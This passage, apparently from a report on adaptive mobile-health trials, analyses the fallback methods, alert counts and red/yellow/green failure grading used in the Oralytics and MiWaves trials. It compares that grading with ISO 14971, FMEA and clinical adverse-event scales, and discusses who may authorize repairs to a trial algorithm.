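| First 2 decision points (today) | Current | From the policy |
| Next 26 (the following 13 days) | Partly guessed | From the policy |
| Remaining 112 | Not used | 0.5 |

For the 26 choices in the middle, the algorithm had the time of day and could calculate the average of recent prompts from the choices it had just made. For the other inputs, it used the participant's latest brushing average and treated the app as unopened the day before, because someone whose phone still follows an old schedule has probably stopped opening the app.

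The assumption that the participant did not open the app the day before is normally wrong on the first of the 13 days, because she must have opened the app to fetch the schedule on the day the service built it. The assumption is correct from the second day for as long as she doesn't open the app.

The error can affect active participants too. Someone who opens the app every day at lunchtime gets her evening prompts from the new schedule but her morning prompts from the previous day's, because the phone displays the morning prompts before she has opened the app. About half the choices made for her would use a partly guessed state, and her app use would be wrong in each of them. The developers expected prompts to work much better for people who had opened the app the day before, so the error would tend to lower her morning action probabilities, at least early in the trial. The error doesn't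 affect the later analysis, which uses the stored probabilities.

### A phone that stops fetching schedules

Suppose a participant opens the app on day 10 and never again. Her phone keeps that morning's schedule through day 70. On day 10, it follows two choices based on her current state. From day 11 to day 23, it follows 26 choices based on the guessed state and the day 10 policy, even though the algorithm updates its policy every Sunday. From day 24 to day 70, it follows 94 choices that the service made with a probability of 0.5, which make up more than three quarters of the choices in the schedule.

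The guessed state can become inaccurate long before day 24. If she had brushed for 100 seconds at every session and then stopped after day 10, her true weekly average would fall to about 44 seconds after three days and to zero after seven. The schedule would still be based on 100 seconds until day 23. The service would build new schedules with her real brushing data every morning, but her phone would not fetch them.

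Personalization may also matter most for participants like her. The algorithm appears to have learned that evening prompts help people who have brushed badly, received few prompts and not opened the app. But a participant who stays in that state for two weeks gets no benefit from what it learned.

For a participant whom prompts don't help, the drawback is extra messages. Over those last 94 decision points, she gets about 47 prompts at a probability of 0.5, compared with the roughly 19 she would get at the lowest permitted probability of 0.2.

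### The other fallback methods

The first Oralytics fallback method was to reuse the schedule already on the phone when the service was down or a new schedule didn't reach the phone.

The second method covered failures in building a schedule, for example when the service could not read a participant's state from its database. The service then made a new schedule with a probability of 0.5 at every decision point and sent alert Y5 to report that action selection had failed and the fallback had run.

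This second method can replace a better schedule with a worse one. If a participant opened the app yesterday, her phone already has 26 personalized choices for the next 13 days. When she opens it today, the app replaces them with coin flips, and if she then stays away for ten days, about 20 of her choices are random when they could have been personalized. A better method would have sent nothing to phones with a schedule less than two weeks old, and used the coin-flip schedule only for new participants and for phones whose personalized choices had run out.

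The third Oralytics method concerned learning. If data were missing or malformed, the service left the record out of the policy update but stored it, so analysts could still examine it later.

MiWaves had one fallback method for treatment decisions and one for updates. If the algorithm did not return a decision, the backend controller chose treatment with a probability of 0.5. If an update failed, the algorithm kept using its last working policy. Trella and colleagues attribute the difference between the Oralytics and MiWaves fallbacks to the trials' architecture. The Oralytics app could work offline from a stored schedule, which protected participants against problems in a data pipeline that the developers did not control. The MiWaves team controlled its whole pipeline, so it could put the fallback in the controller.

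It makes sense to run the fallback outside the algorithm's service, because a crashed program can't run its own fallback. But the MiWaves controller shared a computer with the algorithm, and both failed when the computer ran out of memory. The phone app could have served as a third layer by making the choice at random with probability 0.5 whenever the controller did not respond, then saving the result and uploading it later.

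### How often the fallbacks ran

| Method | Alert | Occurrences | Participants affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics: reuse the schedule on the phone | Y7 | 4 | 94 |
| Oralytics: build a schedule at 0.5 | Y5 | 3 | 7 |
| Oralytics: leave data out of the update | Y2 | 8 | 8 |
| MiWaves: controller chooses at 0.5 | 206 | 2 | 37 |

The dated log that Trella and colleagues published shows why the count of 94 affected participants is higher than the 79 people in the trial. The service was down on 16 and 17 November 2023, affecting 23 participants each day, and on 24 and 25 January 2024, affecting 24 each day. The two outages began 69 days apart and each person was in the trial for 70 days, so hardly anyone can have been in the trial for both. The 94 therefore represents about 47 people, most of them counted twice.

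In the log, the eight cases of excluded data came from two people, one affected for six days in a row and the other for two. The written descriptions of the incidents give lower totals because continuous failures are counted once there, rather than once per day as in the table.

The MiWaves table has no row for failed updates, although the algorithm went back to its previous policy after a crash interrupted an update. The missing row may explain why Trella and colleagues mention three issues that triggered fallbacks while the table lists two occurrences.

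Trella and colleagues conclude from the Oralytics log that the fallback methods were worth the effort. The log supports this conclusion for the backup schedule. The two outages covered 188 decision points, or 1.7 per cent of the trial. About 47 people would have had no prompts for two days each without stored schedules, but anyone who had opened the app in the previous two weeks still got personalized choices. The benefit was modest because the outages were short, but participants would have lost much more in a longer outage without the schedules.

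These counts exclude phones that reused a schedule because their owners had not opened the app. Those phones may well have produced most of the coin flips in the trial. The seven schedules built under Y5 may have led to no more than 14 coin flips if every participant fetched a new schedule the next day, while the one participant who stopped opening the app on day 10 would account for 94.

### What a fallback costs

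The loss of personalization depends on how far the fallback probability is from the one the policy would have used. For example, suppose the policy would have sent a prompt with probability 0.8 and each prompt adds 10 seconds of brushing (a made-up figure). Falling back to a probability of 0.5 then reduces brushing by an average of 3 seconds per decision point. Early in a trial, when most action probabilities are still moderate, the loss is close to zero.

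The fallback sends prompts with a probability of 0.5, which usually makes the later analysis's estimates most precise. A fallback that never sent a prompt would be simpler to program, but the analyst would have no prompted decision points to compare and would have to exclude the whole period from any estimate of the prompt's effect.

Excluding data from learning had very little effect on Oralytics because the eight participant-days contained only 16 decision points and the algorithm pooled data from all participants. If each participant had had a separate model, the six-day failure would have removed six of one person's 70 days of data. Exclusion does more harm when the missing data have something in common. For example, an algorithm that never learns from days with a poor connection may learn the wrong policy for people who often have one.

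The log lists only the learning fallback for those eight days. But the missing app data were also part of the state, so the service must have filled in some value for app use when it chose each day's treatment. It may have used the same guess as the backup schedule, that the participant had not opened the app, but the published accounts don't give the value.

A fallback also makes record-keeping harder, because the probability in use may not be the one the policy last calculated. This was especially difficult in Oralytics, where after 70 days a participant could have 70 schedules in the database with up to 9,800 choices, only 140 of which her phone had carried out. If an analyst took every choice from the newest schedule while the phone was following an older one, the recorded choices would be unrelated to the real ones, because each schedule had its own random draws. Even a large effect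 of prompts would then seem to disappear at those decision points.

Oralytics avoided this by numbering every schedule, recording which one each phone had fetched most recently, and keeping the executed choices in a separate table. In MiWaves, the controller made the fallback choices, so the algorithm's database could be complete only if the controller sent back each choice and its probability of 0.5. A field naming the fallback method would help in both designs, because a stored 0.5 alone doesn't show which failure led to it.

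### Faults that a fallback can hide

A good fallback can hide an algorithm's failure from the monitoring checks. Suppose the MiWaves algorithm had stopped responding in the first week and the controller had chosen each action by coin flip for the rest of the trial. No red check would have detected that the trial had lost its learning algorithm. Participants would still have received a normal mixture of prompts and no prompts, and every action probability would have been within its limits. The run flags would have fired least often, because they raise the fewest false alarms at a constant probability of 0.5.

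Both trials guarded against this by emailing alerts to staff. Trella and colleagues report that the alerts described the error and showed whether a fallback had run. That is enough information for a single failure, but when a failure lasts, staff also need to know how long the fallback has been running and for how many people, which they can't easily see from separate emails.

From 25 to 30 November 2023, for example, the Oralytics service could not get one participant's app data, and the fallback excluded her data from learning each day. This was the longest failure in the log, and it affected no one else. The log does not show why the repair took six days, but the fallback had made it much less urgent.

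A second alert could restore some of that urgency. It would go off when a fallback runs for the same participant on two consecutive days, or for more than a fifth of active participants on one day. In Oralytics, it would have gone off on the first day of each outage and the second day of each app-data failure, so staff would have had few emails to read. It might not have gone off for three other incidents in ten months, the database failures behind Y5.

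The reuse of old schedules needs a different check, because the phone does it without alerting anyone and usually for a harmless reason. The Oralytics database stored the data needed for this check, namely the latest schedule each phone had fetched and the time the service created it. The check could notify staff when a schedule is seven days old, so that they can contact the participant before her personalized choices run out on day 14. If many phones have old schedules on the same morning, engineers should look for a fault in the app or the controller.

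Developers should also test the fallback, because otherwise its first run may come when something else has already broken. Before enrolment, they can switch off the algorithm's service and check that every test participant still gets a choice, that the database has the right probability, and that the alert arrives. They should then leave the service off for a second day to test the alert for lasting faults.

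### Serious failures without a fallback

Trella and colleagues write that a fallback can make only some red issues less severe. They explain that some failures, such as data that never reached the database, have no suitable substitute, and that others, such as a week with too many prompts, become visible only when it is too late.

The second reason is less absolute than the first, because a trial could prevent some weeks with too many prompts by acting on a running count. If a MiWaves participant had received 11 prompts at the last 13 decision points, one short of a red alert, the software could have lowered the next action probability to 0.2. The chance of reaching 12 would then be 20 per cent, rather than the 80 per cent the policy might have set. The choice would still be random, its probability would be within the limits, and the analysis could use it.

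Such a rule is part of the treatment policy, so the developers would have to put it in the protocol before the trial. It would also work poorly in Oralytics, where a phone might follow choices the algorithm made weeks earlier.

### When a coin flip is acceptable

Under the 2024 version of the guidelines by Trella and colleagues, the fallback should use a probability "deemed reasonable in the individual's current context". For a message about brushing, 0.5 is reasonable for almost anyone at almost any time, because an unnecessary prompt is slightly annoying, a missing one does little harm, and the next decision point comes within a day.

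Insulin doses are a harder case because too little insulin leaves blood glucose high and too much can make it dangerously low. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients and reports a first trial of it in 16 people.

The researchers introduced safeguards long before the trial. They trained the algorithm on the records of 12,981 inpatients and used a computer model of patients' glucose responses for its early trial and error, so that this stage did not involve real patients. They also trained it to imitate clinicians' doses, which kept its recommendations within a reasonable range. They then compared it with physicians on past cases, repeated the evaluation with outside data, and ran a prospective study in a hospital before starting the trial.

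The comparison with physicians shows why a dosing algorithm needs such caution. Its doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians and 0.95 for senior ones. About 19 per cent of its doses changed in a different direction from the panel's or differed by more than 20 per cent. The patient model's glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L in the internal test, so a patient with a predicted value of 5.5 could have a true value of 3.4, below the target range of 3.9 to 10.0.

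In the trial, mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and no patient had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose). The trial had no control group, so ordinary hospital care may explain part of the improvement. Sixteen patients are also too few to establish safety. Even if the true rate of severe episodes were about 17 per cent, there would be a 5 per cent chance that none of the sixteen patients had one.

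*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes a second insulin algorithm, which also learned from existing records. Its accuracy at one site poorly predicted its accuracy elsewhere, with an average dosing error of 0.9 units in internal testing and 1.90 units in external validation. It still did better than clinicians in both.

These safeguards make a bad recommendation less likely, but they don't supply a dose when the software fails to produce one. Neither of the methods from the prompt trials would be safe here. If a patient needs insulin at three meals and the software flips a coin to decide whether to give each dose, she has a seven in eight chance of missing at least one. Reusing yesterday's schedule could cause hypoglycaemia if a patient who ate normally yesterday is fasting before surgery today.

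Physicians are a better fallback in hospitals. As Wang and colleagues note, they usually set insulin doses from clinical guidelines and their own experience, so they can take over when the algorithm fails. The alert would have to reach a prescriber before the next dose is due, so a daily dashboard check would be too slow. Because a physician's choice has no known probability, analysts would have to mark those doses and handle them separately from the ones the algorithm chose.

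Randomization may still be acceptable for some drug decisions, but only if a clinician would accept either option for the patient at that moment. If 9 and 10 units of insulin are both reasonable, a coin flip between them does little harm and preserves the comparison. A coin flip between 10 units and none is not acceptable for a patient who needs insulin, even though the software would store the same probability of 0.5.

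## How failures are sorted into red, yellow and green

Trella and colleagues recommend listing the possible failures before the trial and giving each a severity tier of red, yellow or green, so that engineers know which to deal with first when several alerts arrive at once. The tier depends partly on fallback methods. A failure that would otherwise leave participants without treatment is less urgent if the software has a fallback.

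### The three tiers

| Tier | What the failure does | What it triggers | How fast people should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Harms participants' experience or the data's scientific use | Immediate email to the algorithm's developers and a prominent place on the staff dashboard | At once: document the failure, repair it and check the repair |
| Yellow | Stops the algorithm from learning, or from choosing with its latest policy | Immediate email and a dashboard entry | After any red failures |
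| Green | Leaves something that analysts need to know about | A written record for the data analyst | No repair needed, but the record must be complete |

Red and yellow failures trigger much the same alerts but differ in how quickly people should respond. The guidelines give no deadline in hours for either tier.

Repair times in the two trials did not follow the colours' order of severity. In Oralytics, the controller team fixed the blank schedules, a green issue, on the next business day, but a yellow fault lasted six days. The MiWaves teams left one of their yellow faults unfixed for the whole trial. The accounts of the red memory failures don't include a repair time.

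In Oralytics, some red failures could take longer to reach the engineers than yellow ones, because the software emailed yellow alerts immediately but staff checked prompt counts by hand.

The 2026 article by Trella and colleagues narrows yellow to technological failures, such as malformed data, and excludes poor starting values, changes in how people behave and slow learning. An algorithm that learns badly while its software works correctly therefore has no colour, unless it also sends an unreasonable number of prompts. This makes some sense in a registered trial, where the team may not redesign the algorithm anyway. But the problem seems to belong in green, because analysts would still want to know about it.

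### Four questions in order

The guidelines define each tier separately, without a procedure for choosing between them. The definitions imply these questions, in this order:

1. Does the failure harm participants or the data's scientific use? If not, skip the next question.
2. Does a fallback contain the harm? If it does, the failure is yellow. If it doesn't, the failure is red.
3. Does the failure stop the algorithm from learning, or from choosing with its latest policy? If so, it is yellow.
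4. Do analysts need to know about it? If so, it is green, in addition to any colour it already has.

For example, the Oralytics service outage of 16 November 2023 cut off new schedules, which could have harmed participants by leaving them without prompts. The outage was yellow because their phones had stored schedules to follow, and it was also green until somebody documented it.

A failure to save a participant's data is red because the loss makes the data less useful for research and there is no fallback.

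Fallbacks explain why both trials graded a failure to choose a treatment as yellow. In their first paper on the scheme, Trella and colleagues write that fallback methods keep problems with learning and personalization out of the red tier. The colour therefore depends on the trial as well as on the failure. If a team copied the Oralytics list of codes into a trial whose phones didn't store schedules, an outage would be graded yellow even though participants would receive nothing.

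### Green as a duty to document

A green issue is a problem only if nobody documents it. The record should contain the time of the event, the number of participants and decision points affected, any fallback that ran, and the repair. The Oralytics team also planned to record routine events, including the time of every successful policy update.

Most green issues in the two trials came from red and yellow failures. A red failure that engineers have repaired but not yet documented stays open as a green issue. A green label can therefore mean either the mildest kind of event, which Trella and colleagues describe as having no immediate effect on participants or the algorithm, or unfinished documentation for an event of any severity.

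The article lists the memory failures in MiWaves under more than one colour. Low memory is red because it can crash the backend controller. One of the crashes is also the article's example of a green issue, because it interrupted a policy update and the team had to record when the next update succeeded. A log that allows only one colour per incident can't represent both, but a separate yes-or-no field for documentation would let an incident stay red and still be marked as undocumented.

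### The case for the scheme

The scheme rests on three premises, and each is open to an objection.

The first is that harm to people and the loss of irreplaceable data should take priority over everything else. If a policy update fails, the algorithm can catch up at the next one, but nobody can undo a week of excessive prompting or recover a state that the software never saved.

The objection is that this puts very unequal failures in one tier. Failing to save the data from just one of Oralytics' 11,060 planned decision points would have been red, while an outage that stopped new schedules for 23 people was yellow. The scheme also doesn't prioritize between red failures that affect participants and those that affect only data.

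Engineers have good reason to check every failed save quickly, because they don't know the size of the failure when the alert arrives. One failed save may come from a brief loss of connection, or it may be the first sign of full storage, which will soon block everybody's records. Finding out takes only a few minutes. Once the engineers know that they have lost a single record, they have no reason to keep that failure ahead of an outage, and they should be able to lower its colour. Trella and colleagues describe protecting participants as the most important consideration in any clinical trial, so a failure that affects participants should come before one that affects only data.

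The second premise, that a failure can wait if a fallback has contained it, holds only while the fallback lasts, and the fallback may not cover everyone. The personalized part of an Oralytics schedule lasted 14 days, after which the phone followed coin flips. A participant who joined during an outage would have had no stored schedule, so the outage would be contained for the other 22 people but not for the new participant.

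The best solution is to limit how long a failure can stay yellow before it becomes red. An outage could be graded red immediately for anyone without a stored schedule, and after two weeks for everyone else. Developers can work out these limits before the trial, because they know what each fallback provides and for how long.

The third premise is that people find it easier to act on a few tiers than on many. But with few tiers, a single tier can contain failures with little in common. The yellow tier in MiWaves had 66 codes, including one for a malformed logout request, which affects nobody's treatment, and one for the algorithm failing to re-estimate its model.

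One reply is that a tier only has to indicate what to do next. A developer working alone, as in MiWaves, can fix a problem immediately, fix it later or just record it. A fourth tier would help only if it led to a fourth response, and within a tier the developer can use the error code and the number of people affected to decide which problem to handle first. This seems right for small teams, although with only three tiers each grade matters more, since one wrong grade can mean an urgent problem is recorded but not fixed.

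### Disputed grades

The published grades do not always match the answers to the four questions.

| Case | Harm | Contained by a fallback? | Published colour | Colour from the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One participant gets another's assignment (MiWaves) | Wrong treatment, and possibly wrong records | No | Yellow | Red |
| Blank schedules (Oralytics) | No prompts | No | Green | Red |
| Failed save (Oralytics) | Lost data | No | Red | Red |
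| Failed save (MiWaves) | Lost data, unless another copy exists | Depends on the copy | Yellow | Yellow or red |
| Low memory (MiWaves) | None yet, but a crash could stop all prompts | Not if the controller crashes | Red, after two incidents | Unclear |

The MiWaves mix-up was graded yellow, though it came from counting removed participants as active. Trella and colleagues list failing to recognize that a participant is no longer in the trial as a possible cause of red failures. Their first paper, published before MiWaves began, instead gave the example of failing to recognize that a participant had started. The mix-up may well have prompted the change, which would make its yellow grade harder to explain.

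The effects of the mix-up are also unclear. The article describes one participant getting another's assignment, but the table of incident totals describes active participants whom the algorithm could not randomize. If some participants had no random assignment at all, the mix-up damaged the data more than a swap would have.

The tier definitions do not include the size of the harm. This weakens the best argument for yellow, which is that the mix-up did little harm because it happened on the first day, when everyone's action probability was nearly the same.

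The blank schedules are the clearest mismatch between a failure and its grade. Most participants had no prompts scheduled, and the guidelines list communication errors between software components as a cause of red failures. The team graded the incident green because the algorithm's service was working and the fault was in the controller, and algorithm fidelity covers only what the algorithm causes or controls. The grade is defensible as a description of the work left to the algorithm's developers, who only had to document the incident while the controller team fixed it, but it is misleading about what happened to participants.

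The trials graded storage errors differently. Oralytics had a single red code for any error in saving a participant's data. MiWaves had at least five yellow codes for failures to save registration details, the record of a finished decision point, the algorithm's own data records, new model estimates and a copy of the database tables.

Most of the MiWaves grades make sense if the data existed elsewhere. Analysts can recalculate lost model estimates, and the controller had its own records of participants and decision points. The article doesn't give this reason, though. It also grades the check that the Oralytics algorithm can write to its own database as yellow, although the trial coded saving errors as red.

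The MiWaves team added low memory to the red tier only after the two memory failures. A shortage of memory does no harm until something crashes, so strictly the answer to the first question is "no", but the team graded it by what could happen next. That is sensible for a warning, but the possible consequences were just as serious before the first crash.

### Harm, urgency and ownership on one scale

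The colours in these cases are inconsistent because each one combines three separate facts about a failure. The first is the harm it does, which made failed saves red in Oralytics. The second is how soon somebody has to act, which is why an outage became yellow once phones had stored schedules. The third is whose software was at fault, which made the blank schedules green.

Ownership counted differently in MiWaves. The memory shortage affected a cloud computer that several components shared, and the warning emails went to the controller's developers. By the reasoning Oralytics applied to the blank schedules, low memory could also have been rated green.

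A team could avoid this by recording the three facts separately and basing the colour only on harm and containment. For the blank schedules, the record would show that participants were missing prompts, that no fallback was in place and that the controller team was responsible for the repair. The incident would be red for the controller team, and the algorithm's developers would only have to document it.

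### Why the totals cannot rank the trials

| | Oralytics | MiWaves |
|---|---|---|
| Red issues | 0 | 3 |
| Yellow issues | 15 | 1 |
| Green issues | Not reported | Not reported |
| Planned participant-days | 5,530 | 3,660 |

MiWaves looks worse than Oralytics if only red issues are counted. If red and yellow issues are counted equally, Oralytics looks worse, with 2.7 issues per 1,000 participant-days compared with 1.1 in MiWaves, but neither comparison is reliable.

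The teams apparently counted in different ways. The Oralytics total includes a fault once for each day it lasted. The MiWaves total includes the mix-up of assignments only once and excludes the skipped decision points, which could have added up to about 220 issues if the team had counted each one.

The three red issues in MiWaves are probably the two memory failures and the later memory alarm. If so, one of them was a warning that worked. They could also be the events that Trella and colleagues elsewhere call yellow, in which the algorithm crashed or stopped responding and a fallback ran. If those events were also counted as yellow in the totals, MiWaves would have had no red issues and four yellow ones.

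The zero for Oralytics is just as fragile. It leaves out the blank schedules and the seven participants whose saved data turned out to be unusable. The trial's published codes also include no check for low memory, so a near miss like the one in MiWaves would not have raised an alert.

The list of codes changed between publications. In the 2024 version by Trella and colleagues, the yellow codes for Oralytics end at Y6. The 2026 version adds Y7, for an outage of the algorithm's service. Four of the 15 yellow issues have that code. The team may have left Y7 out of the earlier list by mistake. But if they created it after the trial to classify the outages, part of the total depends on a category that did not exist when the failures happened.

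### Other ways of grading failures

Engineers and clinicians have older grading schemes, and each treats harm, probability and cause differently.

ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), covers software as well as physical devices. It assesses risk by combining the severity of a harm with the probability that it will occur. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property (such as data) or the environment. The trials' red category includes similar harms, but also annoyance from too many prompts, which would rarely count as damage to health.

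The standard requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the levels, so two companies could follow it correctly and still reach different decisions about the same fault. Its advantage over the three colours is that each company would have had to write down its criteria.

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis to examine a design before it goes into service. They list the ways each component can fail and score each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on how severe it is, how often it is likely to occur and how hard it is to detect. They then multiply the three scores and use the result to decide which failures to deal with first.

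Neither the colours nor the ISO standard's two components of risk include a separate score for how hard a failure is to detect. The blank schedules would have scored high on this, because no automatic check covered them. A high score before the trial would have been a reason to build one.

However, multiplying the scores can rank a catastrophic failure below a moderate one. For example, a catastrophic failure scored 10, 2 and 2 gets 40 points, while a moderate one scored 4, 4 and 4 gets 64. In 2019, the American and German car industries replaced the multiplied score in their joint handbook with high, medium and low priority levels. That change supports the idea that a few tiers are easier to act on, provided that people know what determines the tier.

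Clinical trials already have a grading scale for harm to patients. The National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025) defines an adverse event as an unfavourable and unintended sign, symptom or disease that occurs around the time of a treatment. It grades each event as mild (1), moderate (2), severe (3), life-threatening (4) or fatal (5).

These grades also combine severity with urgency, since the general description of grade 4 includes the need for urgent intervention. An event counts whether or not the treatment caused it, and its cause does not affect its grade, so severe anaemia is grade 3 whatever the reason. By the same principle, the blank schedules would have had the same grade whichever team's software was at fault.

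The criteria also set thresholds for many events. Anaemia is grade 2 when haemoglobin is between 8 and 10 grams per decilitre, and grade 3 when it is below 8. A trial could set similar thresholds for software failures. For example, a failed save could be yellow if it affected one record, and red if it affected more than 5 per cent of the day's records or if a second attempt also failed.

Clinical grades don't work for software faults, because a missing toothbrushing prompt causes no sign, symptom or disease that a clinician could grade. An insulin trial would need clinicians to grade a patient's low blood glucose and engineers to separately grade the fault that led to the wrong dose.

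### Two incidents regraded

The ISO approach gives different results for the blank schedules and the memory shortage. Users of the standard set their own criteria, so the ones in this example are invented. Harm is minor if participants miss a few prompts, moderate if the trial permanently loses some data, and serious if somebody is injured or the main analysis becomes impossible. Engineers must make the repair at once if the possible harm is serious or if any harm is more likely than not to happen again, but other repairs can wait.

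The standard distinguishes a hazard, which is a possible source of harm, from a hazardous situation, in which people or property are exposed to a hazard.

| | Blank schedules | Low memory |
|---|---|---|
| Published colour | Green | Red, after two incidents |
| Hazard | The controller stops waiting before all the schedules are ready | The cloud computer runs short of memory |
| Hazardous situation | Phones receive blank schedules | The controller and the algorithm crash during the trial |
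| Harm | Participants miss prompts | Participants miss prompts, and the database may lose records |
| Severity | Minor | Moderate |
| Probability of recurrence without a repair | High | Unknown at first, high after two incidents |
| Response | Repair at once | Repair at once |

The blank schedules did little harm to each participant. If staff noticed the problem on a Friday and the controller team fixed it on Monday, a participant with a prompt probability of 0.5 would have missed about three prompts. But the fault was almost certain to return the next morning, because the controller's time limit was fixed and the service needed more time as more people joined. This high probability of recurrence makes an immediate repair necessary, even though the harm was minor.

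The team had no data from which to estimate the probability of low memory until the first incident, but two incidents allow a rough estimate. If incidents happen at random and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one more in a period as long as the one that produced the first two is 1 − e⁻², or about 86 per cent. The chance was higher if memory use was growing with enrolment.

This justifies the late change to red better than severity alone does. The possible consequences of a crash were the same throughout, but after two incidents the team had good reason to expect a third.

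The two incidents have opposite colours in the published scheme but lead to the same response here. Under criteria that allowed a repair to wait whenever the harm was minor, the blank schedules would have had a lower priority than the memory shortage, and participants could have gone without prompts for much longer.

Software faults make the probabilities hard to estimate, because a fault may not appear until a particular condition occurs and then appear every time. ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), a guide to applying the standard, covers risks whose probability nobody can estimate. One cautious approach is to grade such risks by severity alone. Under the invented criteria, low memory would then have been a moderate risk from the start, which might have justified a simple memory alarm before the first participant enrolled.

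An engineer responding to an alert has little time to make such estimates. The team could make them before the trial, when it assigns a colour to each error code, and revise the colour whenever a failure happens a second time.

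## What the flags let human staff do

After a team grades its failures, someone has to find the cause of each one, fix it and record what happened. In Oralytics, clinical staff shared this work with the algorithm's developers, the backend controller team and the app team. The clinical staff enrolled participants, confirmed that each new toothbrush had recorded at least one successful session, and checked the dashboard every day. The developers received the automatic emails. The investigators lead the trial and are responsible for its conduct, but Trella and colleagues give them no specific role in responding to alerts.

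### From alert to record

The request-limit failure in Oralytics, in which the controller returned an empty reply, followed the usual sequence:

1. The algorithm's service tried to read the reply and failed.
2. The service left the affected data out of the policy update, as the fallback method required.
3. The software emailed the developers and added the problem to the dashboard. The alert contained the error code, the name of the endpoint and the participant's identifier.
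4. The developers traced the failure to the request limit.
5. The developers and the controller team changed how the service requested the data.
6. The developers recorded the failure for the analysts.

The software did everything up to the email, probably within seconds. People had to do the rest, and the developers who received the email could not solve the problem alone because the limit was outside their service.

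The blank schedules did not trigger an email, so the clinical staff started the response by contacting both software teams. Both teams investigated before they knew whose software was at fault.

### Agreements between teams

Staff knew whom to contact because the teams had agreed on this before the trial. Trella and colleagues recommend that the teams also agree in advance who will document which data and problems, since no single team can see everything. For example, when the algorithm's service is down, it can't record the controller's attempts to call it.

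One team may repair a fault while another documents it, as happened with the blank schedules. This division makes sense because analysts work mainly from the algorithm's database. But only the controller team knew exactly what it had changed, so an agreement should also require the repairing team to describe the repair.

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European edition of the international standard for trials of medicines, similarly calls for documented agreements that define each party's role. Sponsors, the organizations responsible for trials, may hand tasks to outside companies but remain responsible for the quality of the data. The guideline covers drugs, vaccines and other biological products, so it does not formally apply to an app that sends prompts, but its principles are a useful comparison.

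Some suppliers will never sign such an agreement. Ghosh and colleagues warn that makers of commercial sensors may change their software without notice, for example by altering how a wearable counts steps. The trial team can record each device's software version, if the device reports it, and look for sudden shifts in the data across many participants.

### How long repairs took

| Failure | What brought it to notice | Who repaired it | Reported repair time |
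|---|---|---|---|
| Blank schedules (Oralytics) | Staff reading the dashboard | Controller team | Next business day |
| Service crashes (Oralytics) | Not reported | Algorithm's developers | Next day |
| Lost database connections (Oralytics) | Notification to the developers | Algorithm's developers | Not reported |
| Assignments to the wrong people (MiWaves) | Not reported | Controller team and algorithm's developers | Within one day |
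| Wrong time of day (MiWaves) | Algorithm's developers | App team and algorithm's developers | Within two business days |
| Skipped decision points (MiWaves) | Empty and duplicate records | Nobody | Not repaired during the trial |

These times are short for small research teams, but they may understate how long participants went without the right treatment. The accounts don't record when each fault began, so the blank schedules may have gone out for several mornings before staff noticed them.

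Weekends also delay repairs. If a MiWaves team noticed a fault on Friday morning and took two business days to repair it, they would finish on Tuesday morning. By then each affected participant would have passed eight decision points, or 13 per cent of their time in the trial, and the algorithm would have updated its policy four times.

Restarting a crashed service doesn't always restore treatment immediately. The developers restarted the Oralytics service the day after each crash, yet the trial's log lists two consecutive days without new schedules for each outage. Each restart probably came after that day's morning job was due to run. If so, running the job by hand would have prevented the second day without new schedules.

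A log would settle such questions if it recorded when each failure began, when somebody noticed it, when the team repaired it, and when participants next received the intended treatment.

### Preregistration and the power to intervene

Trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) must register publicly before they start. Trella and colleagues argue that the registered design includes the algorithm, because the algorithm is part of the treatment. If the team rewrote it in the third month, participants who joined in September would get a different treatment from those who joined in March, under the same name. Other scientists would then struggle to tell which treatment had produced the results, or to repeat the trial.

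Trella and colleagues conclude that the algorithm should be autonomous, meaning that its design should minimize the need for major unplanned changes. Ghosh and colleagues agree, and give the MiWaves learning model as an example. Its updates have an exact formula, so the software can calculate each new policy directly. More complex models often rely on repeated approximation, which can fail to settle on an answer, so that someone has to adjust the settings during the trial.

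The objection to full autonomy is that monitoring is of little use if nobody may act on the results. The European guideline puts participants' rights, safety and well-being above the interests of science and society. A team that saw an algorithm harming participants and left it running to protect the registered design would violate that principle.

Much of this conflict disappears if the team plans its interventions. The protocol can specify when people may step in and what they will do, which makes those rules part of the registered treatment and lets another team follow them in a repeat of the trial. Fallback methods already do this for software failures. The team can also amend the registration, and ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register, keeps earlier versions of each record so that readers can see what changed.

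Manual intervention still complicates the statistical analysis. If staff switch off one participant's prompts, analysts have to exclude that period, and the result then applies only to times when staff left the algorithm alone. If staff mostly switch off prompts for people who find them annoying, the remaining data will make prompts look more useful than they are.

### Repairing code or changing the treatment

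Ghosh and colleagues write that trials typically prohibit changes to an algorithm's behaviour after launch, but the MiWaves developers corrected the time-of-day bug during the trial.

The correction doesn't violate the prohibition if the registered algorithm is distinct from the code that implements it. The MiWaves design included the time of day in the state, but the code supplied the wrong time, so the correction made the code match the design. Developers can apply the same test to any proposed change. A change is a repair if it corrects a departure from the protocol, but changing code that already follows the protocol because somebody dislikes its decisions would change the treatment.

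The test doesn't settle every case. After the correction, the algorithm's history still contained mornings labelled as evenings. Leaving them would let the error influence later choices, but relabelling them, though consistent with the design, would suddenly change the policy for everyone whose data went into the shared model. The published accounts don't report which the team did. A protocol could settle this by letting developers correct an input if they have independent evidence of its true value, and requiring them to keep the original for the analysts.

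### Who may authorize each action

The accounts of the two trials do not name anyone who approved the repairs. Under the European guideline, an ethics committee must approve a change to the protocol before it takes effect, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate hazard to participants or, where regulations allow, concerns only logistics or administration. The investigator must promptly report any departure from the protocol made to remove a hazard.

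In the United States, the ethics committee is an institutional review board, and the one at the University of California, Los Angeles, approved the Oralytics protocol. Applying the guideline's wording to a learning algorithm suggests the following division, although local rules may be stricter.

| Action | Example | Who authorizes it | Prior ethics approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart software | Restart the algorithm's database | Developer on duty | No |
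| Repair the data flow or code | Send the time of day with each message | Lead developer, after telling the investigator | Usually not, if the repair restores the registered design |
| Change the learning rule | Set new probability limits | Investigator, through a protocol amendment | Yes |
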